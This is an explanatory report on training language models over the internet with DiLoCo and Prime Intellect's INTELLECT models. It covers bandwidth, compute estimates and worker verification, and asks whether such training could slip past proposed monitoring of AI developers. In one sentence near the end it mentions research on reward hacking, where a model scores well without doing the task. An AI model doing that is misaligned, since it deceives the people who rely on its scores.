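# Training AI models over the internet with small teams: how it works, how far it trails the frontier, and whether it could escape personnel monitoring

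## Why training over the internet is hard, and why it matters for monitoring people

Internet-distributed training means training one AI model on machines in different places that exchange updates over ordinary internet connections. Developers normally train large language models in a single data centre, or a few linked ones, where special cables connect thousands of chips. Since 2024, several small organisations, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI, Teutonic and Pluralis, have trained language models over the internet instead, often on other people's machines.

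Training over the internet interests people who want to build large models without owning a data centre. It also interests people who study how governments could verify an agreement to limit AI, because many of their proposals assume that only a few companies will continue to do frontier training. ("The frontier" means the most capable models at a given date and the computing power used to train them.) That assumption would fail if small, scattered teams could do such training too, but they would first have to overcome slow internet connections, because chips exchange a lot of data during training.

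### How a model is trained

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its *parameters*, together with a fixed recipe for turning a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Pre-training builds a base model from raw text. It starts from random parameters and repeats one short procedure:

1. The software draws a *batch* of text from the training data.
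2. In the forward pass, the chips compute a prediction for every token in the batch, and a formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss.
3. In the backward pass, the chips compute the *gradient*. It has one entry per parameter, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly.
4. An optimizer (a rule for making updates, such as the widely used AdamW) moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss.

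Training DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 235,000 of these cycles, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. Epoch AI divided the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens by a batch size of 63 million tokens.

Post-training, usually a smaller job than pre-training, follows it and makes the base model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers (rollouts), a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Slow connections hinder rollouts less than pre-training, because a machine can keep generating them for a while from a slightly outdated copy of the model.

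No single chip could process 14.8 trillion tokens in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work. The simplest way is *data parallelism*, in which every chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. If each copy followed its own gradient, the copies would drift apart, so at the end of every step the chips average their gradients and make the same update to every copy.

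The averaged gradient has one entry for each model parameter, so the traffic per step depends on the size of the model and not on how much text each chip has processed. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that communication does not hold up the chips as long as the number of tokens per chip per step exceeds the chip's speed (in operations per second) divided by its network bandwidth (in bytes per second). For one of Google's TPU chips, using its fast dedicated links along one axis, that threshold is about 2,550 tokens, which is easy to meet. On a home connection of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), it is tens of millions of tokens per chip, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's whole batch.

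Developers can also use *model parallelism*, in which they split the model so that each machine holds only one part. The machines then have to pass intermediate results to each other in the middle of a step. Pluralis bases its approach on model parallelism.

### How to estimate the size of a training run

The usual measure of a training run is total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. (FLOP *per second* measures the speed of hardware.) For language models the standard estimate is:

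total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) expressed this estimate as about 6N operations per token for a model with N parameters. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for code, explains where the six comes from. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, because the chips must compute gradients for each layer's inputs as well as its parameters, and this brings the total to about six per parameter.

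For example, the LLaMA-3 model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundredth as much.

The formula leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that this omission becomes serious only for very long texts, around 64,000 tokens for a large model.

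The mixture-of-experts design can cause a bigger mistake, because each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The formula has to use the 37 billion, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP; using all 671 billion would make the answer eighteen times too high. The design doesn't reduce bandwidth in the same way, because a batch of millions of tokens uses all the experts, so the machines still have to exchange gradients for all 671 billion parameters.

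### What happens at 60 megabits per second

Epoch AI takes 60 Mbps as a typical upload speed for consumers and works out how long a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take to train at that speed with plain data parallelism:

- Each update involves 671 billion parameters at 32 bits each, sent once and received once. That is about 43 trillion bits.
- At 60 million bits per second, 43 trillion bits take about 8 days.
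- 235,000 updates at 8 days each take about 5,000 years.

This is only the time spent on the network, not the time for the computation itself. The figure is also probably a little low. A separate article, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, gives 63 million tokens as DeepSeek-V3's *maximum* batch size, so the true number of updates was presumably higher.

If an exchange can take at most ten minutes, a 60 Mbps connection can handle a model of only about 600 million parameters (60 Mbps × 10 minutes, halved for the two directions and divided by 32 bits per parameter). That is less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

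Inside a data centre the picture is very different. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, in groups of eight called nodes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) adds that each node has eight network cards of 400 gigabits per second (Gbps), or 3.2 terabits per second in all. This is more than 50,000 times the home connection. By the same crude sum, the 8-day exchange would take about 13 seconds. (DeepSeek did not actually train this way, because it also split the model across nodes.)

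Some internet-distributed runs use faster connections than home broadband. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives speeds of 0.5 to 4 Gbps between the servers in its run. At those speeds, the DeepSeek-V3 example would still take roughly 80 to 640 years, so better connections alone do not solve the problem. Distance also adds delay. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every extra connection along a route adds a fixed delay, and that over long distances even the speed of light in the cable starts to matter. He thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers.

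### DiLoCo: exchanging updates less often

Most of the projects get around the bandwidth problem by exchanging updates much less often. The method they build on is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Call each participant's machine, or group of machines, a *peer*. One round of DiLoCo then goes like this:

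1. **Copy.** Every peer starts from the same shared model, with parameters θ.
2. **Inner steps.** Each peer trains its copy alone, on its own portion of the data, for H ordinary steps with AdamW. It sends nothing during this time. Peer *i* ends up with parameters θᵢ.
3. **Pseudo-gradient.** Each peer subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. The result records how far, and in which direction, H steps of training have moved the model.
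4. **Average.** The peers exchange their pseudo-gradients and take the mean over all k of them: Δ = (1/k) Σ Δᵢ.
5. **Outer step.** A second optimizer treats Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient and updates the shared model. Every peer receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

Douillard and colleagues call the difference in step 3 an "outer gradient", while Jaghouar and colleagues call it a "pseudo-gradient", the more common term among the projects.

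Suppose two peers are training a model with one parameter. Both start from the shared value of 1.00, and they finish their inner steps at 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and the mean is 0.08. If the outer step subtracts the mean, the new shared value is 0.92, the average of the two copies. This is federated averaging, an older method designed for training on many phones at once. DiLoCo instead scales the outer step (by 0.7 in the original experiments) and adds Nesterov momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers and found that plain averaging did poorly and Nesterov momentum did best.

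A pseudo-gradient has one entry per parameter, like a gradient, so each exchange sends as much data as before. But the peers make an exchange every H steps instead of every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Douillard and colleagues chose H = 500, which gives the 500-fold reduction. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, this cuts the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470 and the time from 5,000 years to about ten.

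It is not obvious that this should work, because the workers average models that have trained separately for hundreds of steps. Douillard and colleagues tested it mainly on a model of 150 million parameters, with eight workers, and measured perplexity, a score for prediction error in which lower is better. A single worker reached 16.23. Eight workers with ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30, and eight workers with DiLoCo, using the same amount of computation, reached 15.02, so DiLoCo slightly beat the ordinary method in this test. Doing eight times as many updates in sequence gave 14.72 but takes eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore saves time and traffic, but the model gains somewhat less from each operation than it does with sequential updates.

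The method also worked well when exchanges were infrequent or missed. Perplexity was only 2.9% worse with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50. When each worker missed half of its exchanges at random, perplexity rose by about 2.1%. This tolerance is useful on the internet, where machines drop out without warning.

These models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters, and the gains shrank beyond eight workers. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested how the method behaves as models grow in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight replicas, loss was 3.9% higher than under ordinary data parallelism for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two replicas, the larger model had a very slightly lower loss than under data parallelism. Runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed the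 trend.

Adding peers still makes training less efficient. Epoch AI infers from these results that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the computing power (a factor of 1.5), and extrapolates that 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much FLOP as a data centre for the same result. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, which stop at eight replicas. Charles and colleagues also fixed H at 30 for their scaling laws, so the reassuring trend with model size is weaker evidence about runs with 500 inner steps.

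### Making each exchange smaller

Ten years is still too long, so the projects also shrink what they send. *Quantisation* means sending each number with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, which cuts traffic to a quarter. *Sparsification* means sending only some of the numbers, either the largest or a random selection. With *error feedback*, each peer records what the compression left out and adds it to a later update.

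Nous Research's DeMo and SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant AI's model, both use ideas of this sort. Another refinement, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges different parts of the model at different times while training continues, so communication delays the computation less.

In the running example, adding 8-bit numbers to DiLoCo would cut the ten years to between two and three. Epoch AI concludes that combining such methods would probably make frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, a much more optimistic view than Erdil's. It concedes that each method reduces quality somewhat and that many have not yet been tested at scale or in combination with the others.

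None of this reduces the memory a peer needs, because under DiLoCo every peer still holds the whole model and the optimizer's records. How To Scale Your Model puts the total at about 10 bytes per parameter in a common set-up, so a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 9 billion parameters. A peer training a much larger model has to be a server with several data-centre chips, unless the project splits up the model as Pluralis does.

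### Company networks and pooled machines

Large AI companies also train models across several sites, but they do not depend on the public internet. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Microsoft is planning a wide network of linked sites. They do this mostly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place.

Epoch AI's article on power sketches an extreme version, in which 4,800 km of dedicated fibre connects 23 sites in the eastern United States and carries 6 petabits per second, a hundred million times the 60 Mbps of the home connection. The sites could synchronise in under a quarter of a second, so they would not need DiLoCo. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

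Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that policy discussions keep confusing training across one company's own sites with what the small organisations do. They propose "distributed" for a company that links its own sites and "decentralised" for a community that pools its machines. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) draws a similar line between "organizational" projects, such as Meta's Llama-3, and "community-driven" ones, such as INTELLECT-1. Usage remains inconsistent, and Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both. Only the pooled kind is internet-distributed training in the sense that matters for scattered teams.

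Part of Kryś and colleagues' definition of decentralised training is that it has no central coordinating entity, but they acknowledge that no training protocol has fully achieved this. In practice, a *core team* designs the method, writes the software and runs the training, while *compute contributors* supply hardware. A run can therefore have contributors on three continents and still depend on a handful of people. Some runs are *whitelisted*, meaning that only approved participants can join, while others are *permissionless*, meaning that anyone who meets the technical rules can take part.

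### The connection to monitoring people

Personnel monitoring is a proposed way of checking compliance with an AI agreement, in which governments would track, register or interview the people able to build advanced AI. No such regime exists. The proposal assumes that these people work for few employers in few places, which the cost of computing has so far made somewhat plausible. Transformer reports that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre computing power for frontier models, even counting all their sites together. An engineer who needs a frontier cluster has to work for one of these companies or rent from one. Pooled training weakens that tie, since members of a core team can work in different offices and countries from each other and from the machines. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training staying far behind the frontier.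 Those proposals mostly concern chips and data centres, but the same applies to monitoring people, because a scattered team is a serious gap in an agreement only if it can train a model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

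## Prime Intellect's three INTELLECT models

Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company, took DiLoCo from small experiments to a model with 10 billion parameters. Fortune (2024) reported that the company wanted to let anyone contribute computing power, money or code to open AI models in return for a share of ownership. In July 2024 Prime Intellect published OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of DiLoCo, and over the next year and a half it released three INTELLECT models.

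The numbering looks like a series of ever larger distributed runs, but the amount of work done over the internet fell from one model to the next:

| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 32 billion | 106 billion (12 billion active per token) |
| Starting point | Random parameters | QwQ-32B | GLM-4.5-Air-Base |
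| Prime Intellect's training | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
| Work done over the internet | All the pre-training | Generating rollouts | None |

### INTELLECT-1: pre-training across three continents

INTELLECT-1 follows the design of Meta's Llama 3. Its peers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, mostly web text with some code and mathematics, between 10 October and 22 November 2024. Jaghouar and colleagues report 30 contributors and up to 14 peers at a time, in five countries on three continents. Each peer was a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, so the run used 112 chips at its peak. Home computers could not take part because DiLoCo needs too much memory. The eight chips in each server shared the memory load over fast internal links, so only the traffic between servers crossed the internet.

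The peers exchanged pseudo-gradients every 100 inner steps, a more cautious choice than the 500 in the original DiLoCo experiments, and sent them as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Together these measures cut traffic 400-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism. Jaghouar and colleagues also mention a 2,000-fold cut, but that would need 500 inner steps. The final fifth of training began at step 74,700, which implies about 93,000 steps and about 930 exchanges in total.

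To turn a pseudo-gradient into 8-bit numbers, the software handles each of its blocks (the entries for one matrix of parameters, for example) separately:

1. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the numbers in the block.
2. It divides the range from μ − 6σ to μ + 6σ into 256 equal buckets, and moves any number outside the range to the nearest end.
3. It replaces each number with the label of its bucket. There are 256 labels, so each one fits in 8 bits.
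4. The receiver replaces each label with the average of the numbers that fell into that bucket.

Adding the pseudo-gradients in 8-bit form would lose precision, so the peers convert them back to 32 bits before adding and round to 8 bits again only when sending. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that rounding a pseudo-gradient does less harm than rounding the model's parameters, because it affects only the latest change to the model.

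The peers formed a ring, and each passed pieces of the sum to its neighbour until every peer had the total. The slowest link therefore delayed the whole exchange. The team found that a fast internet connection could suddenly slow down for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring the speed between every pair of peers and picked the ring order whose slowest link was fastest. All the servers also had to join one virtual private network, which became a bottleneck, especially between continents.

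Each round had about 38 minutes of computing. How long the exchange took depended on how far apart the peers were:

| Location of peers | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing | Share of the chips' peak speed used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange (baseline) | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
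| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Jaghouar and colleagues give inconsistent times for a global exchange, with a range of 1 to 7 minutes in one place and an average of about 10 minutes in another. Epoch AI uses 7 minutes. The measured median of 469 seconds, or 7.8 minutes, is the best figure to use because it agrees with the share of time spent computing: 38 / (38 + 7.8) = 83%. A typical global round therefore spent 17% of its time communicating, more than the 2–10% that Jaghouar and colleagues give for the run. Some global exchanges took twice as long as the median.

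These times depended on good connections. Sending and receiving 10 billion 8-bit numbers means moving about 160 gigabits, which takes 40 seconds at 4 Gbps and a little over 5 minutes at 0.5 Gbps. On the 60 Mbps home connection, the same transfer would take about 44 minutes, longer than the computing phase.

#### How peers joined and left

The run began with four peers and grew to 14. A new peer first had to download the current model from one already in the run. The team tried letting the others keep training during the download, with the new peer joining at the next outer step and contributing a pseudo-gradient of zero. This worked, but loss jumped slightly during the new peer's first steps. The team therefore paused training for everyone until the download finished, which took 30 to 60 minutes. New peers joined only every few days, so the pauses wasted little time.

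To detect departures, the software had every peer send a signal every two seconds and removed any peer that stayed silent for six seconds. If a peer failed in the middle of an exchange, the rest tried again without it. This handled single failures, but when four of 12 peers dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

All these safeguards deal with accidents. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no safeguard against a contributor who deliberately sends a false pseudo-gradient, so the run depended on trusting the people who supplied the servers.

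#### How good INTELLECT-1 was

Jaghouar and colleagues compared the base model with older open models that developers had trained in data centres. The closest in size and training data are Meta's first LLaMA models, from early 2023:

| Model | Training tokens | Total FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
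| INTELLECT-1 | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, on which guessing scores 25. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a short passage, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. INTELLECT-1 scored about two points higher than the smaller LLaMA model on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but clearly lower on HellaSwag. The larger LLaMA model scored higher than INTELLECT-1 on all three.

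On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, INTELLECT-1 scores between the two LLaMA models, as expected for its budget, though nearer the smaller one. That is a respectable result for a first attempt, but it doesn't show how much DiLoCo reduced the model's quality, because the LLaMA models used different data and the team did not train a second copy of INTELLECT-1 in a data centre for comparison. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the model lagged behind the best open models of its day, which had trained on at least ten times as many tokens.

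Post-training raised the MMLU score to 49.9 and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 8.1 to 38.6. This stage did not test distributed training. Hugging Face's *INTELLECT 1 Instruct* (2024), the model's information page, credits the post-training to another company, Arcee AI. Arcee also used outputs from Llama-3.1-405B, a far larger Meta model trained in a data centre, so some of the improvement came from that model.

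### INTELLECT-2: rollouts from strangers

Prime Intellect said in *INTELLECT-1 Release* that its next step was to scale up to frontier model sizes, but it turned to reinforcement learning instead. INTELLECT-2 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than pre-training its own. It then trained QwQ-32B further on 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 Python programming problems.

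Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a run in which contributors' machines ("workers") generated the rollouts and a central cluster, under the company's control, updated the model. One step went like this:

1. **Publish.** The central cluster releases the latest parameters.
2. **Generate.** The workers download them and write 16 answers to each assigned problem. One step uses 256 problems, so it needs 4,096 answers.
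3. **Score.** A program gives an answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A program with some failing tests gets 0, because partial credit could reward code that merely memorises the public tests. The score also falls slightly if the answer is longer or shorter than the prompt requested.
4. **Verify.** Trusted machines check that the workers really generated the answers with the right model.
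5. **Compare.** The training software works out each answer's *advantage*, its score relative to the other answers to the same problem. If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, so in the simplest version a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
6. **Update.** The cluster makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. It does this in eight optimizer steps of 512 answers each, and then publishes the new parameters.

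If these stages ran one after another, the workers and the cluster would each sit idle while the other worked. *Asynchronous* reinforcement learning avoids this by having the workers keep generating answers with an older copy of the model while the cluster trains on those that have already arrived. In INTELLECT-2, the answers came from a copy two steps old. With the main run's longer answers, sending out the parameters took 14 minutes and collecting enough verified answers took another 29. The total of 43 minutes was about the length of two 21-minute training steps, so the cluster rarely had to wait.

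Training on answers from an outdated model could impair learning. Before the run, the team tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that rewards rose just as they did without a delay, even when the answers were up to four steps old. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the test model was much smaller than INTELLECT-2 and its answers were short.

#### Why rollouts suit weak connections

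INTELLECT-1's peers had to stop computing for every exchange, and each exchange ran in both directions. A rollout worker only has to receive the parameters, and it sends back mostly text. At 10,000 tokens per answer and four bytes per token, the 4,096 answers in a step total about 160 megabytes across all workers, whereas INTELLECT-2's parameters take up 62 gigabytes. Workers also never have to exchange anything with each other, so a slow machine contributes fewer answers but doesn't delay the others.

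Workers also need less memory. How To Scale Your Model gives a figure of 10 bytes per parameter for training, so training a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 320 gigabytes. Generating text with it takes 62 gigabytes for the parameters, plus some working space. Jaghouar and colleagues say workers can therefore run on consumer-grade chips. But a contributor would need several, because 62 gigabytes is more than one ordinary gaming card can hold.

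The weak point is the download, which grows with the model. The asynchronous method hides the delay but doesn't shrink the file. At the run's average speed of about 590 Mbps, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored at 16 bits per parameter, would take about five hours to reach the workers. The run's 14-minute download already depended on connections much faster than most homes have. On a 100 Mbps line, the same 62-gigabyte file would take 83 minutes, or about four training steps.

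#### How the parameters reached the workers

SHARDCAST, Prime Intellect's system for sending out parameters, works like the networks that deliver video. The central cluster cuts the file into pieces and sends them to relay servers, and workers start downloading the first pieces before the last ones have reached the relays. Each worker picks relays at random but favours those that have recently been fast and reliable, because the fastest relay would clog up if every worker chose it. The worker then computes a checksum (a short code that changes if any part of the file does) and compares it with the one from the central cluster.

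The workers could have passed pieces to each other without any relays. The team decided against this because it would have revealed the workers' internet addresses to one another and exposed them to attack.

#### How the team checked the workers

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the team had to assume that some workers would cheat. A worker could save money by running a smaller model, for instance, or choose only easy problems. Several checks guard against this:

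- **The right model.** While it generates an answer, the worker records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. This method, TOPLOC, tolerates the small differences between types of chip but detects a different model or one with less precise numbers.
- **Tokens from the right model.** A worker could write with a small model and then run the text through the large one just to get the fingerprint. The large model would find many of those tokens improbable, so the validators also look at how likely each token was.
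- **Complete answers.** Long answers cost more to generate. An answer must therefore reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.
- **Assigned problems.** A formula based on the worker's address, the step number and the number of its earlier submissions picks the problems, and a validator can repeat the calculation.

A validator can check an answer up to 100 times faster than a worker can generate it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished answer all at once. The validator can also check just a random sample, since workers do not know which answers it will pick. In the run, checks usually took less than a minute, and recording the fingerprints slowed the workers by only about 1%. A worker that failed a check was penalized and lost its place in the run.

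The check on scores is less thorough. Workers ran the programming tests on their own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe checking that the reported scores fall within set bounds. They say more complex programming tasks would need stronger protection for the machines that run the code.

#### How much the volunteers contributed

The workers did 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster, or roughly 80% of the total, partly because many answers are useless for training. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the software discards the group and the workers generate more. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the workers' share to rise as models take on harder problems, where correct answers are rare.

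Epoch AI says that INTELLECT-2 coordinated more than 800 nodes, and calls it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run up to December 2025. In their technical report, Jaghouar and colleagues give no node count but thank 18 contributors by name. Both figures could be right, because one contributor can run many machines, and machines joined and left during the run. Eight of the 18 names also appear among the contributors to INTELLECT-1, so although the run was open to strangers, a good part of its computing power may have come from people the company already knew.

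The run was permissionless only for the people generating answers. Prime Intellect controlled the training cluster, the validators, the relay servers and the software that assigned the work. The team planned to replace the assignment software with a peer-to-peer design, because a failure in that software could have stopped the whole run.

#### What the model gained

The main result is that INTELLECT-2 scored about the same as the model it started from:

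| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so even the largest gain is less than one extra problem. Scores on the training tasks rose much more clearly, so the model did learn, but little of what it learned carried over to other tests. It also did not learn to keep its answers to the requested length. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that QwQ-32B had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement, and suggest that a better base model or better training problems would have helped.

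The training was also unstable, for reasons unrelated to the internet. Each token's update depends on the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. The standard formula limits this ratio for good answers but not for bad ones. If the new model makes a token in a bad answer 100 times more likely than before, that token gets 100 times the normal weight, and one such update can damage the model. The team capped the ratio at 4 for bad answers. This helped a lot, but other instabilities remained, and in the team's preliminary experiments the models eventually collapsed. That limited how long the team could safely train, which may be another reason the gains were small.

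When the INTELLECT-2 project launched, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that loose federations could become a new kind of AI developer if models like INTELLECT-2 turned out to be good and economically valuable. They would join the few large developers that AI policy focuses on. INTELLECT-2 made the federation look workable, but the model did not meet his condition, because anyone could already download QwQ-32B and get nearly the same performance.

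### INTELLECT-3: back to one cluster

INTELLECT-3, from November 2025, is much larger and much more capable than the other two, but none of its training took place over the internet. It started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a mixture-of-experts model by the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of work, including preliminary experiments, on 512 Nvidia H200 chips. The chips sat in 64 servers connected at 400 Gbps by InfiniBand, a type of data-centre network.

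The team first fine-tuned the model on worked examples, many written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and then used reinforcement learning. The second stage kept INTELLECT-2's asynchronous design and ran on a newer version of the same software, prime-rl. Sixteen servers trained the model while 44 generated rollouts. Besides maths and code, the tasks now included science questions, logic puzzles, web searches and repairing faults in real software projects.

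The scores were much better than those of the model's closest relative, GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai had post-trained from the same base:

| Benchmark | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 75.8 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 61.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| GPQA | 73.3 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 81.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.3 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 17.9 |
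| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 73.9 | 81.9 | 67.1 | 84.6 |

The comparison with GLM-4.5-Air is the most informative, because both models started from the same base and differ only in their later training. INTELLECT-3 scored higher on all six tests, by up to eight points. Senghaas and colleagues also say that it beats open models of its size "across the board", but in their own results GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model of similar size, scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench and three points higher on GPQA.

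These tests are also weak evidence of performance on tasks that require many actions in a row. Design for Online's *Prime Intellect*, a model listing that relays scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows weaker results on such tasks, with 9.1% on a hard test of command-line work and 26.6% on a test of conversations with customers. The listing is second-hand, but its maths score matches the one Prime Intellect published.

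#### Why the company used a single cluster

Senghaas and colleagues do not say why they stopped using contributors' machines, but they explain that the cluster needed a fast network because the slowest server determines the speed of all the others when they combine their gradients. They tested the connections before every run and used an automatic search to find any server with a faulty connection.

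The way the rollout servers received new parameters suggests one reason this run would have been difficult over the internet, although the company does not make this argument. As soon as an update was ready, the servers paused, loaded it and continued writing the same answers with the new model. A step took about 25 minutes with this feature and more than twice as long without it. At 16 bits per parameter, INTELLECT-3's parameters take up about 212 gigabytes. At the 590 Mbps of the INTELLECT-2 run, each update would have taken about 48 minutes to reach the workers, and the cluster would have been almost two steps ahead by then.

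The kind of task is another obstacle. To repair software, the model may take up to 200 turns running commands and editing files inside a copy of a real project. Prime Intellect built a separate service to run this untrusted code safely, and its programming tasks alone used more than 4,000 isolated environments at once. By contrast, INTELLECT-2's workers only had to run short programs on their own machines.

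Prime Intellect has not yet demonstrated a distributed version, but neither obstacle rules one out. The workers could use older parameters, as they did for INTELLECT-2, and send their code to a central service. Senghaas and colleagues note that the rollout servers can operate across several clusters, and Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger decentralised reinforcement learning runs.

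### Which claims the three models support

Prime Intellect has made several claims for its approach, and each model bears on a different one.

The claim that large-scale training is no longer confined to large corporations rests mainly on INTELLECT-1. A small team pre-trained this 10-billion-parameter model on borrowed servers across three continents and kept them computing 83% of the time. However, the servers were data-centre machines with good connections, and the run supports the claim only for models of modest size, not for frontier models.

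Prime Intellect's launch post of April 2025, *INTELLECT-2*, claimed that decentralised training suits reasoning models even better than it suits pre-training. The run supports the engineering side of this claim, since contributors supplied about four-fifths of the computation and the team could quickly check work from people it did not trust. The post also said that decentralised training could now reach state-of-the-art performance, but the evidence for that is thin. INTELLECT-2 roughly matched strong open models of its time only because QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from, already did.

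INTELLECT-3 is evidence that a small company with a few hundred good chips can use post-training to improve a strong open base model more than its original developer had. Its 106 billion parameters are not a measure of how far internet-distributed training has come.

### What Prime Intellect has done since

Prime Intellect does not appear to have trained another model over the internet since INTELLECT-2. The dated list of posts on the company's blog, which runs to 5 June 2026, includes no such run. The closest project was SYNTHETIC-2, in the summer of 2025, in which contributors generated four million reasoning examples for later training but did not update a model. According to Epoch AI, they split the model that generated the examples across several machines. Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blogs, also lists a post from 21 June 2026 on the performance of prime-rl at "1T scale",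 presumably a trillion parameters. An unannounced run is possible, but it would be unusual, because the company publicised both of its distributed runs from the day they started.

Prime Intellect's releases in 2026 were mostly tools for other developers. In February it introduced Lab, a platform on which customers train their own models, and it made another release in May. Later that month it launched Hosted Evaluations, a service for running benchmarks. In June it joined an Nvidia coalition for open models and showed how to post-train Nvidia's Nemotron 3 on Lab. It also kept publishing research, including work on AI agents and on reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task.

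Sacra's company profile, *Prime Intellect*, lists the same products as the company's sources of income: chip rental, managed training, inference (running finished models for customers) and isolated environments for running code. Sacra describes the rented chips as globally distributed, but renting them does not necessarily mean distributed training, because a customer can rent a single cluster through Prime Intellect and train an entire model inside it.

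Prime Intellect's sales pitch has also changed. In 2024 the company spoke of a community that would train models together and own them jointly. When it raised $130 million in July 2026, the funding statement on the website of Intel Capital, one of its investors, emphasised that each company could train models on its own product and keep the advantage for itself. The statement still promises open frontier models, and Prime Intellect still gives away much of its software.

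## Nous Research's optimizers and the Psyche network

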